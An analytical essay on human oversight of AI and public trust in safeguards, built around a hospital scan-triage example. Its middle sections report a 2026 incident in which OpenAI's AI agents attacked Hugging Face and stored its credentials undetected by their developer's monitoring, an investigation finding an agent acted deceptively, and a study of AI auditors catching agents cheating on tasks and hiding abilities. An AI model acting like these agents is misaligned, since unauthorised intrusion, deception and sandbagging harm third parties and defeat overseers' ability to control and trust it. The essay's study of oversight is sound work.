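Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and, as Sterz and colleagues report, argued that there is little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Such requirements may then serve mainly to legitimise flawed systems.

The danger is greatest when people accept a worse system because they expect a human to check it. Suppose the hospital would normally reject a system that misses 8% of urgent cases, but buys it because a radiologist will review the slow queue. Out of 10,000 urgent patients, the system misses 800. If the radiologist misses half of those, 400 are left waiting, four times as many as with the 1% system and no review.

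Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on that oversight. Sterz and colleagues reply that dismissing oversight altogether would be a mistake, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. The two positions are compatible. If a hospital has tested its radiologists on cases the system is known to have missed, it can rely on them to catch about the same share in practice. Without such a test, it should judge the system as if nobody were checking.

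Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person absorbs the blame after an accident, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. A radiologist could easily end up in this position if they had 30 seconds for a scan and nobody had told them about the system's weakness at the bedside.

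Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to show when it is fair to blame an overseer. They argue that she is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the hospital denied her any of these, it should examine its own decisions before hers. Overseers seem to sense when they lack these conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

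Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but thinks better institutions can compensate. He proposes designing oversight as institutionalised distrust, an idea he takes from democratic government. Democracies make officials give reasons, limit their powers and replace them at intervals, because anyone in office may prove unfit. The hospital could similarly rotate the reviewing radiologist, record every change to the queue and have a colleague reread a sample of scans. The colleague should not see the earlier decision first, or she may defer to it. Article 14 follows the same principle when it requires two separate confirmations for biometric matches.

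This answers Green well for decisions that people can review one at a time. It helps less when a system takes more actions in a weekend than its overseers could review in years.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested oversight on that scale. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later gave a fuller order of events:

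| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face |
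| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but only six days after the attack ended. The alert concerned separate activity, and OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face at first. The wording of the July statement could therefore give readers too favourable an impression. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and had already disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

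In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, OpenAI had the power to stop the agents at any time but didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face knew that someone was attacking it and could shut the intruder out, but it couldn't control the agents.

Hugging Face also relied on AI to find and understand the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security signals helped flag the intrusion. AI agents then worked through the attack log in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

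### Records too long for people to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

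METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also mistook the name of one agent for a phase of the agents' project, and learned otherwise only on their third visit.

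METR was particularly worried that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR found no instance of its own AI agents lying to it, but couldn't rule out that they had. It was less confident in its conclusions than it would have been in a simpler case that people could investigate by hand, but it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

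The records were also incomplete. METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received a broader set after pointing out the gaps. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Checks like this are a good use of reviewers' limited time.

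In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well several models could find misbehaviour that human reviewers had already labelled in a collection of transcripts. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities.

If 100 of 10,000 transcripts showed an agent hiding its abilities, an AI auditor with those rates would find 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms. People would then read 575 transcripts instead of 10,000, but they would miss the other 20 cases. The auditor is in effect another scan system, so people again have to decide how many misses are tolerable. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where people need to catch almost every case.

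An auditor may also miss errors that it shares with the system it checks. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used to analyse them. DeBardeleben argues that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. A model from another developer might have missed different errors, although Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models are lenient towards other models from the same company.

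Because people can't approve thousands of actions an hour, they have to decide beforehand what agents may change, which signs of trouble will halt them automatically and who can shut them down. On 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of it.

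## Whether safeguards change public trust

A hospital can put up a notice that a doctor checks the AI system's results. Patients may then trust the system more, but they can't tell from the notice whether they should. The notice would be true whether the radiologist catches nine in ten of the system's misses or always follows its ranking. Using the earlier figures, ten of every 10,000 urgent patients would wait in the slow queue in the first case and 100 in the second. Researchers have mostly studied whether safeguards raise trust, and much less often whether the increase is justified.

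### How many people trust AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to trust AI, either in general or in a particular use. Overall, 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. For AI in healthcare, 52% were at least somewhat willing. More people rated AI's technical ability positively (65%) than its safety and ethics (52%). KPMG, an accounting firm that sells audits and advice, helped pay for the survey, but a team at the University of Melbourne carried it out independently.

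The same team had surveyed 17 of these countries in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By the later survey, the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, but willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of the 17 countries. A newer American poll also shows that rising use is poor evidence of rising trust. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while trust in its answers hardly changed, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

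Results also depend on whom or what people are asked to trust. Quinnipiac University asked about information from AI in a poll described by The Decoder. Pew asked about companies in a survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues. CBS News (2026) asked about federal policy, and TechEquity asked about state and federal government in its *2025 California AI Compass* (2025).

| Object of trust | Who answered | Result |
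|---|---|---|
| Information from AI | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time |
| AI companies | US public and AI experts, 2025 | 59% of the public and 55% of the experts have little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly |
| US government policy | 2,064 US adults, May 2026 | About two-thirds think it probably or certainly won't ensure appropriate use of AI |
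| Governments' control of AI | Californians, 2025 | 35% trust the state government and 32% the federal government |

The experts in the Pew survey doubted companies almost as much as the public did, so ignorance of the technology can't fully explain the public's doubts. Teaching people how AI works might change how much they trust its answers, but it wouldn't give them much reason to trust the companies.

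### Why support for regulation is weak evidence

Most people say they want AI regulation. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% agreed it was needed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California and found that majorities favoured requiring companies to test their most advanced systems for safety. In another Carnegie survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. These results do not show that a testing law would make these people trust AI.

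People who distrust AI have the most reason to want rules for it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 86% of people in Finland wanted regulation and 25% were willing to trust AI, the lowest share in the survey. In India, 48% wanted regulation and 76% were willing to trust AI. Many Finns may want protection from AI without expecting to trust it once it is regulated.

People may also doubt the government that makes the rules. TechEquity found that 70% of Californians wanted government safeguards, twice the share that trusted the state to control AI. Nationally, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that more people want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. That September poll came only four months after the one in which most Americans doubted that federal policy would ensure AI is used properly.

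Gillespie and colleagues asked people more directly whether safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average across eight safeguards, 83% agreed. Agreement was highest for the right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86%. It was 84% for both human intervention and accuracy monitoring, and lowest for assurance by an independent third party, at 74%.

These answers are people's predictions of how they would feel, and agreeing takes no effort. A patient who says that an audit would reassure her hasn't seen an audit, paid for one or learned who the auditor is. The narrow range of scores also suggests that many people approve of safeguards in general. The lower score for independent assurance gives some reason to doubt that audits will win over the public, though some people may not have known what the phrase meant.

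In the same survey, believing that current AI regulation is adequate correlated strongly with trusting AI (0.67, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the researchers' statistical model, this belief combined with confidence in the organisations behind AI predicted trust better than expected benefits, perceived risks or knowledge of AI did.

The link could run in either direction, since people who already trust AI may assume that it is properly regulated. The survey's wording may also explain part of the link. Respondents rated the adequacy of regulation through four statements, one of which was that there are enough safeguards to make them "feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Anyone who trusts AI is likely to agree with that, regardless of what the law requires.

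Most people (83%) knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the EU's AI Act was already law there. Better rules could still increase these people's trust by making the AI they use safer, but rules can't reassure people who have never heard of them.

Researchers could learn more by asking the same questions before and after a rule takes effect, in countries that have the rule and similar ones that don't. They will be able to do this when the EU's main rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. If trust rose faster in the EU, the rules would be a plausible cause. To find out whether the increase was deserved, researchers would also have to measure whether the systems had become safer.

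### What labels and notices do

Experiments can test how people's answers change when a safeguard is varied. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance, which matters more to a patient whose scan might wait in the slow queue.

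A single word can also change attitudes. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word did not significantly affect how people judged three specific scenarios, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent. The label is not evidence of benevolence, so any trust it added in this way was unfounded.

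Later studies have asked what people think of the labels themselves. In the interview study *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels, but some were sceptical of regulation, and there was concern that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined labels that mark images as AI-generated. It concluded that such labels work only if people trust how they are applied, and that this trust is fragile when images are mislabelled. A certificate for medical software certifies something different, but one well-publicised mistake could damage trust in it in the same way.

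None of these studies compared a certificate from a strict auditor with one from a lax auditor, so they don't show whether people can tell a meaningful label from an empty one. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same certificate, then telling one group about the record of the strict auditor described earlier and the other about the lax auditor's. Someone who starts out 70% confident in the vendor's claim should become 92% confident after a pass from the strict auditor, but only 76% after one from the lax auditor. If both groups went from 70% to 90%, the lax auditor's group would be 14 points too confident.

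Such an experiment would be cheap because it would need few participants. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap, half the correct gap. The researchers could then repeat it without describing the auditors' records, since real certificates seldom mention them.

Human review seems to reassure people more than most safeguards. A June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults found that about half or more were open to AI analysing medical scans if a person reviewed the results (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Yet 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% preferred having a human and AI read scans together, even when told that AI could outperform people (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*,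 2026).

This preference may conflict with accuracy. In the pooled experiments discussed under human oversight, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A hospital could therefore gain patients' trust by adding a reviewer who makes the results worse. Patients may also have good reasons to want a person involved, such as having someone to question or complain to. But the hospital could give them a named doctor for this without letting the doctor overrule every ranking.

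### When distrust is reasonable

A system can meet every requirement and still serve one group of patients badly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 urgent patients come from one small community. The scan system misses 4% of them and 0.8% of everyone else, so a patient from the community is five times as likely to be missed. That makes 20 misses in the community and 76 elsewhere, for an overall miss rate of 0.96%. The vendor's claim of at most 1% is therefore true, and an honest auditor could certify it.

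She may suspect this without having seen the figures. If the hospital has a history of dismissing her community's symptoms, she has some evidence that it didn't check how well the software works for people like her. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* also counts past surveillance or exclusion as grounds for distrust, and these could be evidence of the same kind. A certificate from the same hospital, or from a regulator that ignored earlier complaints, should reassure her less than it reassures a patient whom both have treated well, so the two patients can reason equally carefully about the same certificate and reach different conclusions.

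Surveys can measure how groups differ in their trust, but not whose distrust is reasonable. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of upper-income Americans and 25% of lower-income Americans expected AI to improve patients' health. Since 2022, the share expecting AI to make health outcomes worse had risen by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Past mistreatment may partly explain these increases, but the share also rose by 16 points among adults under 30, so other things must be changing people's minds too.

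Distrust, like trust, can be reasonable but mistaken. If the hospital's doctors dismissed the community's symptoms, software that ranks scans without data on who the patients are might serve that community better. A patient who refuses it would again rely on the people who gave her reason for distrust, and she might wait longer than patients who accept it. Respecting her distrust should therefore include helping her avoid these consequences.

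The hospital could instead look for the evidence she lacks. To support a miss rate of at most 1% in the community, it would need 299 of the community's urgent cases with no misses. If the community makes up 5% of urgent patients, an ordinary sample would need about 5,980 urgent cases to include that many, so the hospital should seek out the community's scans specifically. It could also give people chosen by the community access to the results and the power to suspend the system. If the results were good and some patients still refused, the hospital would have done its part, and those patients might have reasons that no test of the software could address.

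### Raising trust or raising trustworthiness

One reply is that governments should make AI trustworthy and let trust follow. Knowles and Richards come close to this view. They object to treating distrust as an inconvenience that slows the adoption of AI, and argue that the public has good reason not to trust AI until regulation makes companies accountable. They also say distrust is useful because it draws attention to where AI falls short of society's values.

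Making AI systems trustworthy should come before raising trust in them, because a government that aims directly at trust can succeed with advertising, without improving the systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who worried about evaluators' independence, also told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models for show, to reassure the public, without really trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Honest disclosure may lower trust for a while. A hospital that publishes its missed cases can look worse than one that never counts them, so officials who judged hospitals by patients' trust would reward the one that doesn't count.

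But safeguards may not increase public trust. Patients can't see that a vendor has improved its testing, and most people don't know which laws protect them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the term "trust gap" for the lack of an outside signal of good results, and their certification scheme is meant to close it. If patients can't tell trustworthy systems from bad ones, they may refuse help that would have saved them. Governments therefore have to care about trust as well, though not only about how much people trust AI.

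Suppose two towns each have equal numbers of good and bad AI systems. In the first, 80% of people trust any system they meet. In the second, 70% trust the good systems and 20% trust the bad ones. Average trust is 80% in the first town and 45% in the second, so a survey of general trust in AI would rank the first town higher. But people there misjudge systems half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the second town. A better survey would cover particular systems whose performance researchers had already measured, and report how much more people trusted the good ones than the bad ones.

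The hospital could apply the same idea to its notice. Telling patients that "our radiologists catch half of the urgent scans that the system misses" would help them more than telling them that "a doctor checks every result". Where oversight is weak, the more exact notice would probably lower trust, which would be appropriate.
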